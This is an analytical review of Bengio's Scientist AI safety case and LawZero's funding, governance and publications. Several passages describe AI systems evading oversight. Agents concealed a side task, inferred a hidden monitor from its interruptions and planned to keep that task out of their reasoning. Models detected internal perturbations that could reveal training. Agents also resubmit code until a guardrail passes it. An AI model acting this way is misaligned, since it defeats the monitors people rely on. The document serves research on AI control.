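Training involves chance, since the network starts from random numbers and sees its data in a random order. The safety bound limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts predictors into loss bands, groups with about the same training penalty and so about the same overall distance from the posterior. The bound uses two numbers:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random.
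- *C* is the most that training multiplies this share by in any band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

In the proof, training puts the predictor into some band, and the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is an average of those shares, so it can't be larger than *C* × *R* either. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1, which is no use.

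The safety case therefore depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to cause them severe harm. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

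They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the figure means very little. A predictor that had learned one false idea, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the share might then be nearer to 1 per cent. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they learn in one case to similar cases, but this spreads their mistakes too. An appendix to the safety case describes a related danger, that harmful errors may lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on its penalty.

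Consequence invariance is the main reason to expect a small *C*. If training never rewards predictors for causing *H*, it does not directly select for those that would, though it could still favour them by accident. Sorting predictors into loss bands partly addresses this, because it compares dangerous predictors only with others of similar accuracy. But training also favours whatever is easiest to learn. If a network can learn "flattery never hurts anyone" more easily than the complicated truth, *C* may be large even though training never rewarded the harm.

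The safety case also includes a simpler result that does not rely on these estimates. If the guardrail is adequate, a predictor that matches the posterior exactly is safe whatever *C* and *R* are. No real predictor will match it exactly, however. The bound was supposed to cover imperfect predictors, but it currently gives no number for any of them.

### Whether a predictor can develop goals anyway

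Well before the safety case, people interested in AI safety argued about whether predictors could have goals. One commenter on the forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that its examples assumed a scheming agent already trapped in a box, whereas in practice people make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions by their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

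Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this worry, that training for accuracy might produce a network containing an optimiser with its own goals. They reply that pursuing a harmful goal would show up as a pattern of coordinated errors, which is rare according to the bound. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because a network with a goal encoded in its weights would have the same goal on every query without needing to remember anything. Still, the main point is a good one. Today's chatbots are trained to imitate people who have goals and are then rewarded for their effects on users. A predictor trained without such imitation or rewards would probably be less likely to have goals. How much less likely is unclear, because the bound meant to answer this depends on *C* and *R*, which are unknown.

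### Telling the truth or saying what people believe

A perfectly consistent predictor could still learn to interpret "*x* is true" wrongly, as "a well-informed person would conclude that *x*". The two interpretations agree on almost every record that people have made. Critics raised this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, against Bengio's 2024 proposal. Christiano and two colleagues had described it in 2021.

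The new design addresses this problem more fully than the old one. Facts and claims have different forms in the data, so users can ask directly for a fact. Measurements and proofs give the predictor some direct examples of truth, including cases where the experts had been wrong. The explainer must state its reasons in words, and training penalises inconsistent reasons. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a hidden second meaning would make the predictor's account of the world more complicated, so training should tend to avoid it.

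That last argument is doubtful here. The predictor already has to model what experts think in order to explain what they write, so it would already represent "what an expert would conclude". It can learn the difference between truth and expert opinion from experts' past mistakes, but only from mistakes that people eventually found. There are no such examples in subjects that people can't check at all, where a superhuman predictor would be most valuable.

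Bengio and colleagues say that they have only partly solved the problem, and that knowledge the network can't put into words may stay hidden. They say their bound doesn't require a full solution, because a predictor that hid the truth about harm would make coordinated errors. But a predictor that confused truth with expert opinion could make thousands of errors in the same direction from that one misunderstanding. This seems to me the most serious of the technical objections, and the safety case contains no answer to it.

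### Guarding a more capable agent

A guardrail can block a harmful plan only if it can detect the harm. An agent that is better at computer security than the guardrail could propose code with a flaw that the guardrail cannot find. Bengio answers, in the white paper and elsewhere, that checking is usually easier than inventing, and that a guardrail can refuse when it is uncertain.

Both points have limits. The proof systems that Fornasiere and colleagues cite let the checker require a proof in a form it can check. An agent trying to hide a flaw won't supply one, and a guardrail that refused all code it couldn't fully understand would block much of what companies want agents to do. An agent can also keep submitting new versions until one gets through, as attackers do with today's safeguards.

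The guardrail can be less capable than the agent overall. It may only have to predict harm well, and a company can limit the number of attempts the agent gets. But the guardrail can't be far behind in the fields where the agent might do damage, so someone will have to keep improving it as agents improve. The safety theorem doesn't cover this case, because Bengio and colleagues exclude questions designed to mislead the predictor, which are the kind a hostile agent would ask.

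### Turning the predictor into an agent

The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asks how a tool that someone has ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. The difference is small for Scientist AI. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues explained that it can be turned into an agent by repeatedly asking it what one should do to achieve some goal, doing that, and telling it what happened. Under the safety case, a system can be an agent even when its predictor is not, but any agency would then be in the outer code, where people can see the goal and the rules for pursuing it.

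Bengio has since come to see this as an opportunity. In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin that he had put too much emphasis on the system's lack of agency. After the guardrail, he plans to build an agent from the same predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose on that basis. He said much the same mathematics would show that this agent was safe.

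He has not yet shown that it does, and the safety case does not cover agents built on the predictor, which he leaves for later work. Choosing the best action makes errors matter more. Suppose the predictor's estimates are right on average but each is a little too high or too low. A program that compares a thousand actions and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick an action whose estimate is too high. This also applies to estimates of safety. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more actions, even if the predictor has no goals.

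Scientist AI may lose in the market because it is not an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will beat tools because they can act without waiting for people and decide for themselves what to learn and compute. Bengio thinks that an honest system might be more capable, because it learns what is true instead of what people say. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest more in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand it, as he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their current methods.

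The mathematics is now public, but it doesn't show that the system would be as capable as its rivals. Bengio and colleagues argue only that someone could in principle recover an ordinary language model's predictions from a good Scientist AI, which would mean that contextualization loses no information. They did not test whether training would cost the same. For now the objection from competition is largely correct. Companies could still use a pure predictor as a guardrail, but they would not replace their agents with it unless the law required them to or Bengio's agent worked.

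### An honest system in the wrong hands

Bengio and colleagues do not include misuse in their safety case. An honest predictor would be very useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, because it doesn't flatter users or repeat the mistakes people make in online instructions.

The white paper proposes a partial answer. Users would be allowed to ask only for facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents, which would rule out questions like what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out questions with dangerous answers. Fornasiere and colleagues were optimistic that the first two restrictions might be enough for a safe public version, though they also wanted rules on who could use it.

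Their optimism seems misplaced. A recipe consists of facts, so a user could replace the question about the chemist with a series of questions about whether one substance reacts with another at a given temperature. Most of these would look harmless on their own. The filter would have to recognise the pattern across many questions and perhaps several accounts. It also wouldn't help if someone stole the system and removed the filter.

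Bengio told Wiblin that he now saw a way to avoid loss of control but not catastrophic concentration of power, which he thought was probably more likely as a result. He added that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. If Scientist AI worked perfectly, it would therefore become more important to control who uses it, and Bengio would still need the laws and treaties he has been asking for.

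### Results that would count against the case

The safety case is specific enough for experiments to refute parts of it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors, grouping them by training penalty and searching each group for dangerous ones. If a group contained many, *R* or *C* would be too large for the bound to help. Finding none would prove much less, because the search might have missed them. Random networks almost never reach penalties as low as a trained network's, so measuring *R* where it matters most would need indirect methods, perhaps borrowed from statistical physics.

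They also propose checking whether anything that steers training, such as the size of its corrections to the network, can be used to tell which of two equally accurate predictors is dangerous. If so, training could be selecting the dangerous ones by accident.

Honesty would be easier to test. Researchers could ask whether a claim is true and, separately, whether people say it, using different wordings and languages. They could choose subjects that most people are wrong about but that measurement has settled. If the answers about facts followed popular opinion instead of the measurement, contextualization would have failed in its main purpose.

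The case would suffer most if a predictor followed every rule in training and still underestimated the harm from its own use. One such failure might be bad luck, which the bound allows for, but several in 20 independent training runs would be incompatible with a claimed risk of one in a million. LawZero could run a version of this experiment with small networks in a simulated world, where researchers can calculate the correct posterior and count every harm.

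## LawZero's money, staff and experiments

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to run experiments of this kind and eventually to build Scientist AI. So far it has attracted large funding commitments but produced few results. Donors had promised it more than US$35 million by August 2025, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million. Its list of publications includes one experimental paper, about models that other organisations built. It plans to show its first working products in 2027.

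### From Mila to a separate nonprofit

Bengio's team developed LawZero inside Mila and launched it on 3 June 2025. Mila is LawZero's operating partner, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to the institute.

LawZero (2025) said at its launch that it was a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", which could compromise safety. The concern about markets fits Bengio's view of the race between companies, and a nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy. But OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because donations would not cover the computing power it wanted. Computing power is also LawZero's largest expense, so being a nonprofit protects it only while funders will pay for computing without expecting a return.

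Bengio was president of LawZero at first. He now shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who used to run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company whose software reduces energy use in buildings. Bengio is also the scientific director, and Ramadori is also the executive director.

In January 2026 LawZero named its first board, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, a charity for girls. The directors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar had helped shape SB 53 by leading California's expert group on AI with Li and a third colleague. Bengio is also a director, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, a Romanian report on his interview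 with Fortune. LawZero also has an advisory council, which includes Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden.

LawZero calls this board independent. Two of the six directors have close ties to the organisation, Bengio as its founder and Pisano as the head of its operating partner, but the other four could outvote them. Those four are not AI researchers. They can question LawZero's budget and priorities, but they would have to ask Bengio or bring in someone else to find out whether Scientist AI is working. LawZero's *Team* page lists some people who could help, including the founder of METR, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and the head of Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, but being listed there is weak evidence of how closely they check the work.

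LawZero launched with just over 15 researchers. By February 2026 it had about 30 employees and planned to have more than 100 within a year. It also took on trainees that summer through MATS, a programme for people who want to do AI safety research.

### Who pays

Bengio raised about US$30 million from private donors before launching LawZero. Some accounts give the figure as $40 million, roughly the same sum in Canadian dollars. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy also contributed. Bengio told Axios the money should pay for about 18 months of basic research, which would last until the end of 2026.

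LawZero expected to spend about US$1.7 million a month. In 2017 Bengio had told Open Philanthropy that the most he could use productively on AI safety was $400,000 a year, about a quarter of that monthly figure. He was now hiring engineers and paying for computing power, whereas before he had funded a few students to work on theory.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for work on safety benchmarks, algorithms, and uses of its methods in science and drug discovery. LawZero said this brought its total funding to more than US$35 million, which suggests the grant was about US$5 million.

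The Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support LawZero. The Globe and Mail's *Ottawa plans major investment in AI pioneer's non-profit* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing more than $100 million. LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted, either from the government or in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Canada and Germany also signed a declaration on AI that month. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries.

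They announced the money on 16 September 2026, at an AI conference in Montreal. The only breakdown comes from the Polish news channel TVN24, whose *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converted to more than C$160 million. The sum is slightly more than the official total of C$300 million, perhaps because the official figure is rounded.

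LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, so BetaKit overstated it by writing that LawZero had "secured" that amount. In the announcement, LawZero didn't say what conditions the governments have set, when they will pay or whether they have paid anything yet. They could pay much less than C$300 million if LawZero misses its targets or a new government changes its mind.

LawZero plans to use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and build a dedicated computing facility in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. It told The Globe and Mail that "the vast majority" of its spending is on computing power. The September announcement doesn't include the facility's opening date or number of chips.

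LawZero's government package of C$300 million is a little over US$200 million. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to invest US$195 billion to US$205 billion that year. At that rate, Alphabet spends the equivalent of LawZero's package in about ten hours. Much of Alphabet's investment goes into data centres for search, video and cloud customers, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between the two research budgets. But even 1 per cent of Alphabet's investment would be about nine times the package.

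### Can a model tell that someone has disturbed it?

LawZero's *Research* page lists three papers. Two, the 2025 proposal and the white paper, describe Scientist AI and report no experiments with it. The third reports an experiment by Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues, including Bengio. They tested whether a language model can detect a change to its internal workings when the text it reads stays the same.

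Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Fornasiere and colleagues picked one sentence and disturbed its activations in one of two ways. In some trials they masked part of the activations, which imitates dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. In others they added Gaussian noise, random amounts drawn from a bell curve. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence they had disturbed or which method they had used.

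The researchers tested models from three families that anyone can download, Llama, Olmo and Qwen, with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. All the models easily detected the disturbance and found the right sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With five sentences to choose from, random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Naming the type of disturbance was harder. The models learned to do it from correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Qwen3-32B also had some success without examples, and its accuracy rose as the disturbance became stronger. Fornasiere and colleagues then gave it examples with the labels "dropout" and "noise" swapped. It learned these less well than the correct labels, which suggests that it already associated each name with the right kind of disturbance.

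This matters for safety because developers have used dropout in training, while some add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell the two apart might be able to tell whether it is in training, even if nothing in the text indicates this. The International AI Safety Report had warned that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Making the wording of a test more realistic would not remove a clue inside the network.

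The experiment is still several steps from showing that this happens. The questions stated that there had been a disturbance, so the models didn't have to notice it unprompted. Developers train many recent large models without dropout, so those models would not have this clue. Detecting a disturbance is also different from acting on it, and the models did not switch from good behavior when they found signs of training to bad behavior when they didn't.

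The result also casts doubt on LawZero's own safety case, which assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors and that few predictors would make them all. A predictor with a reliable sign that it was no longer in training could make all those errors through one learned habit, yet make none until people started using it. Training with consequence invariance should not favor such a habit, but the habit may still be more common than the safety case assumes. LawZero could reduce this risk by running the network exactly the same way during training and use.

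### No working system on show

The experiment doesn't test Scientist AI. The models had all gone through ordinary training on uncontextualized text, so the paper gives no evidence about whether a predictor trained LawZero's way would be honest or useful. The closest experiments to such a test, the 6-billion-parameter GFlowNet model of 2023 and the exploding bandit of 2024, came before LawZero, and neither used contextualized data.

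LawZero may have done more than its list of papers shows, since in late November 2026 the list still left out the safety case it had released in July. But Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a very favourable article published on 10 November, gives 2027 as the year LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products, so outsiders had no finished product to test in 2026. They could check the proofs and train small predictors by following the published requirements, though these don't include a method for contextualizing text.

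Bengio said in January 2026 that his work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. His confidence rested mainly on theory, because the safety case did not appear until six months later and any demonstration was at least a year away. He may turn out to be right, but many machine learning methods with good mathematics have done worse in practice than simpler ones.

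LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail for AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company that uses such an agent could install the guardrail without the developer's help, because the company can inspect what the agent tries to do on its systems. Starting with these customers would be practical, but guardrails they installed would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself. To prevent a similar attack, LawZero would have to persuade developers to use the guardrail in their own tests.

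A convincing demonstration would have to measure false alarms as well as how many harmful actions are blocked. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent takes is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. About ten in every eleven blocked actions would be false alarms, which might lead a busy customer to switch the guardrail off.

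LawZero would also need to compare its guardrail with an ordinary language model told to look for harmful actions, which is easier to build. If both block the same number of harmless actions but Scientist AI catches clearly more harmful ones, the new training method probably helped. Outsiders should choose the test cases, because LawZero could otherwise tune its system to them without meaning to.

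### Government money and independence

If Canada and Germany pay in full, they will have supplied about six-sevenths of the money LawZero has announced. That is hard to reconcile with LawZero's old statement that it is insulated from government pressure, which BetaKit quoted in its article on the funding. LawZero's own announcement omits the statement and describes an "independent" board instead. That claim is more modest and easier to defend, but a board can only decide how to respond to pressure and can't stop a government from withholding the next payment.

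Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would help ensure AI is built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned good jobs, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, spoke of technological sovereignty. These goals probably explain why the computing facility will be in Canada and the new office in Berlin, and neither location does any obvious harm to the research.

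A more serious conflict could arise later between LawZero and the governments funding it. At its launch, LawZero said that AI should be "a global public good", but a government that pays for sovereign technology may want its own industry to benefit first, and may object if LawZero gives a valuable system away. A guardrail that only Canadians and Germans used would do little about dangerous agents in California or China. Bengio hasn't said which aim would take priority. In the September announcement he used the ministers' language, saying that the funding would improve both countries' "technological sovereignty".

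Ministers who have announced C$300 million will also want a success to point to, and LawZero may find it hard to tell them that, for example, contextualization doesn't work. The funding could make Bengio reluctant to complain that Canada has no law on advanced AI, though he would be a natural person to do so. There is no sign that he has become more cautious. A week after the announcement he asked the Security Council for compulsory licences and told it not to rely on the companies. But he was criticizing the companies and governments in general that day, and had no need to single out the two governments that were paying him.

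On the other hand, governments pay for most university research, and professors regularly publish results that ministers dislike. Bengio's professorship and reputation don't depend on LawZero. The two governments contribute similar amounts, so neither can shut the project down alone. Neither country is home to any of the leading AI companies, so they have less reason than the United States to protect those companies from regulation. But Canada had already committed about C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models.

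Private money has its own drawbacks. Several of the first donors had spent years funding work on extinction risks, and might have been disappointed by a finding that the risk was small. LawZero now lists the chip company Nvidia among its philanthropic backers. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from the AI boom that Bengio wants to slow down, and LawZero intends to spend most of its money on computing power. The announcement doesn't say how much Nvidia gave, and a small gift would matter little.

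LawZero depends on governments, as many good research institutes do, and should stop describing itself as insulated from them. The funding agreements would show how much this matters. The important terms are who owns the results, whether payments are tied to deadlines, and whether either government can delay a publication. LawZero could answer most of the criticism by publishing the agreements.

### Reaching the necessary scale

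Bengio did not expect the launch money to be enough. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he told The Guardian in June 2025 that LawZero would start with open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thought this scale was necessary because a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors.

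The governments, LawZero's largest investors so far, promised their money before it had any experimental evidence. The theory and the summer's incidents seem to have been enough to persuade them. The early commitment was lucky for LawZero, whose first funds were due to run out around the end of the year.

By a rough calculation, LawZero could afford one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Californian bill, if it spent little on anything else. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity. At an assumed price of US$2 an hour for each chip, it would cost about US$140 million, or around two-thirds of the government package.

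Frontier models were probably well beyond that size by 2026. GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, according to outside estimates. The interim safety report's lowest projection for the end of 2026 was 40 times as much, or 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would cost more than US$1.1 billion at the same price. Newer chips do more work for each dollar, and LawZero may pay less to use its own facility than it would to rent, but these savings would have to be very large to close the gap. A developer also needs many smaller runs to find out what works before attempting a big one.

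Scientist AI may need more computing power than an ordinary model of the same ability. LawZero has to train an explainer as well as a predictor, and the system averages over several sets of proposed explanations for each answer. With ten sets, a guardrail that estimated the risk both with and without an action would call the predictor at least 20 times per action. The customer would pay for these calls on top of the agent itself. LawZero could save money by checking obviously safe actions with a smaller model, if that model could reliably recognise them.

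Contextualizing the data should cost less than training the model. A language model needs roughly two operations per internal number for each token it processes. One with 8 billion internal numbers could process 10 trillion tokens, a typical amount for training a large model, with about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is less than 1 per cent of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Rewriting the text or using a larger model to judge difficult cases would add to the cost, but LawZero could probably afford to prepare the data for a model that is too expensive for it to train.

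In 2025 Bengio suggested starting from an open-source model. LawZero would then only have to retrain it on contextualized data, avoiding most of the training cost, which other companies have already paid. But LawZero's safety case rules out using such a model, because it has already learned to imitate people. A guardrail made this way might work well and still have acquired the implicit agency that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. LawZero could sell the guardrail in 2027 as an improvement on existing monitors, but could not claim that its theorem applies to it.

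The remaining option is for a large AI company or a group of governments to train the full system. A company would do this only if Scientist AI proved competitive or the law required something like it. Governments could afford it more easily, since US$1 billion is small beside their defence budgets, but they would have even more reason to want control of the result. LawZero can therefore stay fairly independent if it remains small, but raising enough money to match the leading AI companies would mean answering to whoever provides it.

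## How the output divides between research, advocacy and institutions

In 2023, according to LawZero's biography of him, Bengio decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic AI risks and developing AI for the benefit of all. About 85 per cent of the preprints that carry his name from January 2023 to October 2025 are ordinary machine learning, on subjects such as battery materials, solar forecasts and bird species, but the change shows in the papers he led. Only one of the 32 papers he led in 2023 fell outside ordinary machine learning, compared with six of 11 in 2025. Two of the six were technical safety research, two were policy or position papers, and two were scientific assessments.

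### Counting the papers

DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science, lists 145 preprints by Bengio for those 34 months. A preprint is a paper that researchers post online, usually before peer review. Counting only preprints avoids counting a paper twice when a conference or journal publishes it.

The table is this reference's own tally of papers by main purpose, judged mostly from their titles. Technical safety research offers or surveys methods for making AI systems safer or for finding out whether they are safe. Policy and position papers argue for what governments, companies or researchers should do or think. Scientific assessments summarise the evidence for governments. Everything else counts as other machine learning, including a few papers on consciousness and creativity. The numbers in brackets show how many of the papers have Bengio as first or last author.

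| Period | Technical safety | Other machine learning | Policy and position | Assessments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 (0) | 58 (31) | 3 (1) | 0 (0) | 61 (32) |
| 2024 | 6 (1) | 34 (13) | 3 (0) | 1 (1) | 44 (15) |
| 2025, to October | 3 (2) | 31 (5) | 4 (2) | 2 (2) | 40 (11) |
| All three years | 9 (3) | 123 (49) | 10 (3) | 3 (3) | 145 (58) |
| 2026, sample | 6 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 22 |

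The last row is only a sample of the 22 newest titles on Mila's list at the start of November 2026, leaving out one paper already in the 2025 row. The sample includes published articles as well as preprints, and Mila doesn't give the order of the authors. The sample also misses early 2026, when the second International AI Safety Report came out, so the zero for assessments is misleading. Mila's list also has six titles from the end of 2025 that are not in the table. Four are on ordinary machine learning, one is the second key update to the safety report, and one is an appeal to support OpenReview, a website for peer review.

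Some papers could reasonably go in another column:

- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues against building certain systems, as a position paper would. It counts as technical because it also proposes a design, Scientist AI.
- *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) tested a method that Bengio hoped to use in a guardrail. It counts as other machine learning because it presents the method as a general one.
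- *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) looks like an assessment because so many experts contributed. It counts as a position paper because it says what researchers should study.

The table does not include Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony. Obvia, a Quebec research organisation, lists a revised transcript among his publications, but DBLP does not.

Moving these papers would not change the overall picture, but a broader definition of safety research might. Of the 123 papers on other machine learning, 30 have GFlowNets in their titles, and Bengio's 2024 guardrail was meant to use GFlowNets to approximate the posterior. If all 30 counted as safety research, its share would rise from 6 to 27 per cent. That would be too generous, because most of these papers improve the method in general or use it to design things such as molecules and crystals. Their number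 also fell from 20 in 2023 to seven in 2024 and three in 2025. It would probably have risen if Bengio's group had been writing them mainly to prepare for Scientist AI.

The share of papers outside ordinary machine learning rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2024 and 2025, and reached 41 per cent in the 2026 sample. The 2026 figure is imprecise because a single paper changes it by more than four points. The count of technical safety papers for 2023 is zero, partly because research takes months to write up and Bengio only changed direction that spring.

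He first published his technical ideas on his blog. In a sample of 11 posts from April 2023 to June 2025, three are technical, one from 2023 and two from 2024. The other eight argue about risk and policy or announce a new organisation, as *Introducing LawZero* did in June 2025. The sample can't show how often he blogged about other subjects, but it does show that he was working on technical safety by May 2023, more than a year before his first preprint on the guardrail.

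### The papers he led

The last author of a machine learning paper is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work. Bengio was the last author of 30 preprints in 2023, all of them ordinary machine learning. He was the last author of 12 in 2024 and seven in the first ten months of 2025, a rate of about eight a year.

This is the best evidence in the list about how he spends his time. His name still appears on dozens of ordinary papers, but other senior researchers now lead most of them. He was Mila's scientific director until 2025, the year he founded LawZero, and is now Mila's scientific adviser. He still has a research group there, and Mila's page lists eight doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers, several of whom he co-supervises. Students who came to study molecules or tree crowns will keep publishing on those subjects whatever his own concerns are, so the 123 ordinary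 papers reflect the size and momentum of his group more than his priorities.

Bengio is the first author of nine of the 145 preprints, and seven of those nine are outside ordinary machine learning. The seven are the three assessments, two papers on the guardrail and Scientist AI, the Singapore Consensus, and the 2023 version of the paper on AI risk that later appeared in *Science*. First authorship means less for the assessments, because he is listed first as chair and dozens of other people did much of the writing.

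Paper counts also give every title equal weight. The first full International AI Safety Report counts as one paper, and so does a short paper on tree crowns. A 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models also counts as one, though it has 41 authors, including Bengio. Most of his speeches, committee work and meetings with ministers never become papers, so the count probably understates advocacy and institution-building the most.

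### Who does the technical work

A small but growing group writes the Scientist AI papers. Seven people wrote the 2024 paper on the guardrail, 13 wrote the 2025 proposal, and 16 wrote the 2026 safety case. Only Bengio, Michael Cohen and Damiano Fornasiere worked on all three, and Bengio is the first author of each. Ten of the 16 people who wrote the safety case, including Bengio, work at LawZero. Four others are at Arb Research, a research consultancy, one is at Oxford, and Cohen is at Berkeley.

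Bengio is probably more than a figurehead, since he set out the main ideas in blog posts under his own name before the papers appeared. Being listed first doesn't prove that he did most of the mathematics, because a famous founder may come first for other reasons. Cohen had been working on cautious agents and reward-seeking for years, and the programme would have looked different without him.

About half of Bengio's technical safety papers aren't about Scientist AI. In 2024 and 2025 he co-wrote two papers on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and one on training small models to screen text for harm. Someone else is first author on all three. The small screening models resemble the ordinary guardrails that LawZero's product will have to outperform.

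Two newer papers on Mila's list matter for any guardrail, including LawZero's. For *Noticing the Watcher*, Bengio and his co-authors gave AI agents a main task and a side task to conceal, and told them, falsely, that their written reasoning was private. A hidden monitor read the reasoning and stopped the attempt whenever it looked suspicious. The most capable agents worked out from the interruptions that somebody was reading their reasoning, and were confident of this in up to 19 per cent of attempts. In rare cases an agent decided to keep the side task out of its reasoning, but every agent that decided this discussed the side task openly in its next attempt.

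The monitor still worked, but each time it blocked an agent, it also gave the agent information. A Scientist AI guardrail would do the same. An agent doesn't need to see the guardrail to learn that certain actions never go through, and a more capable agent might then do what these agents only intended to do. A company could make it harder for an agent to learn from a blocked action by ending its task immediately afterward, though this would make false alarms more disruptive.

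The other paper, *CIAware-Bench*, tests whether a model can tell that a safety system has rewritten part of its work. Across 11 frontier models, accuracy ranged from slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing to 87 per cent. Accuracy was higher when a different company's model had done the rewriting, perhaps because each company's models have their own style. If LawZero's guardrail ever corrects an agent's actions as well as blocking them, the agent may notice the corrections.

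### What other researchers have done with the ideas

Two of the theoretical papers, the guardrail paper and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, passed peer review at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and DBLP lists both in the conference proceedings. Peer reviewers can find errors in a proof and judge whether its assumptions are reasonable, but they can't tell whether a full-sized system would satisfy those assumptions.

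Researchers from another field have started to build on the safety case. Orr Paradise and Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, worked on *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models*, which is also on Mila's list. The paper examines whether someone can check that a predictor's answers agree with one another. Suppose a predictor puts the probability of rain at 0.6, the probability of wind if it rains at 0.5, and the probability of both at 0.4. These answers contradict each other, because the first two imply that the third should be 0.3. A person can check three answers by hand, but a predictor can answer more questions than anyone could list.

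The paper's solution is an interactive proof. An untrusted prover supplies an encoded set of probabilities meant to match all the predictor's answers. A checker reads a few parts of the encoding, questions the prover, and tests the predictor on a few inputs. The checker will probably detect a predictor whose answers are too inconsistent, and the time needed grows only moderately with the predictor's size. LawZero's white paper had mentioned this kind of weak but trustworthy checker as a comparison.

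The result is useful, but it concerns only consistency. A predictor can be perfectly consistent while being certain that the Earth is flat. It can also be consistent while taking "*x* is true" to mean "experts believe *x*", and the possibility that it would do so is the most serious technical objection to Scientist AI. The proof also still needs a prover that can construct the encoding, and Bengio and his co-authors call it a first step towards training models to prove their own consistency. Since Bengio and Oliver Richardson of LawZero helped write the paper, it extends their programme rather than testing it independently.

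The largest outside investment in related ideas is Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, but it is not independent of Bengio, who became its scientific director. A better sign of uptake would be for an outside group to train a small predictor by the published rules and report whether it is honest.

### Comparing the four kinds of work

| Work | What it has produced | What has followed | When people can judge it |
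|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | Letters, testimony, speeches and part of an EU code | Binding duties in Europe, and weaker laws or none elsewhere | Mostly now; the code in a few years |
| Assessments | Two full safety reports, an interim report, two updates and a preliminary UN report | A shared vocabulary and an indirect link to a Californian law | The findings within months; the influence over a decade or more |
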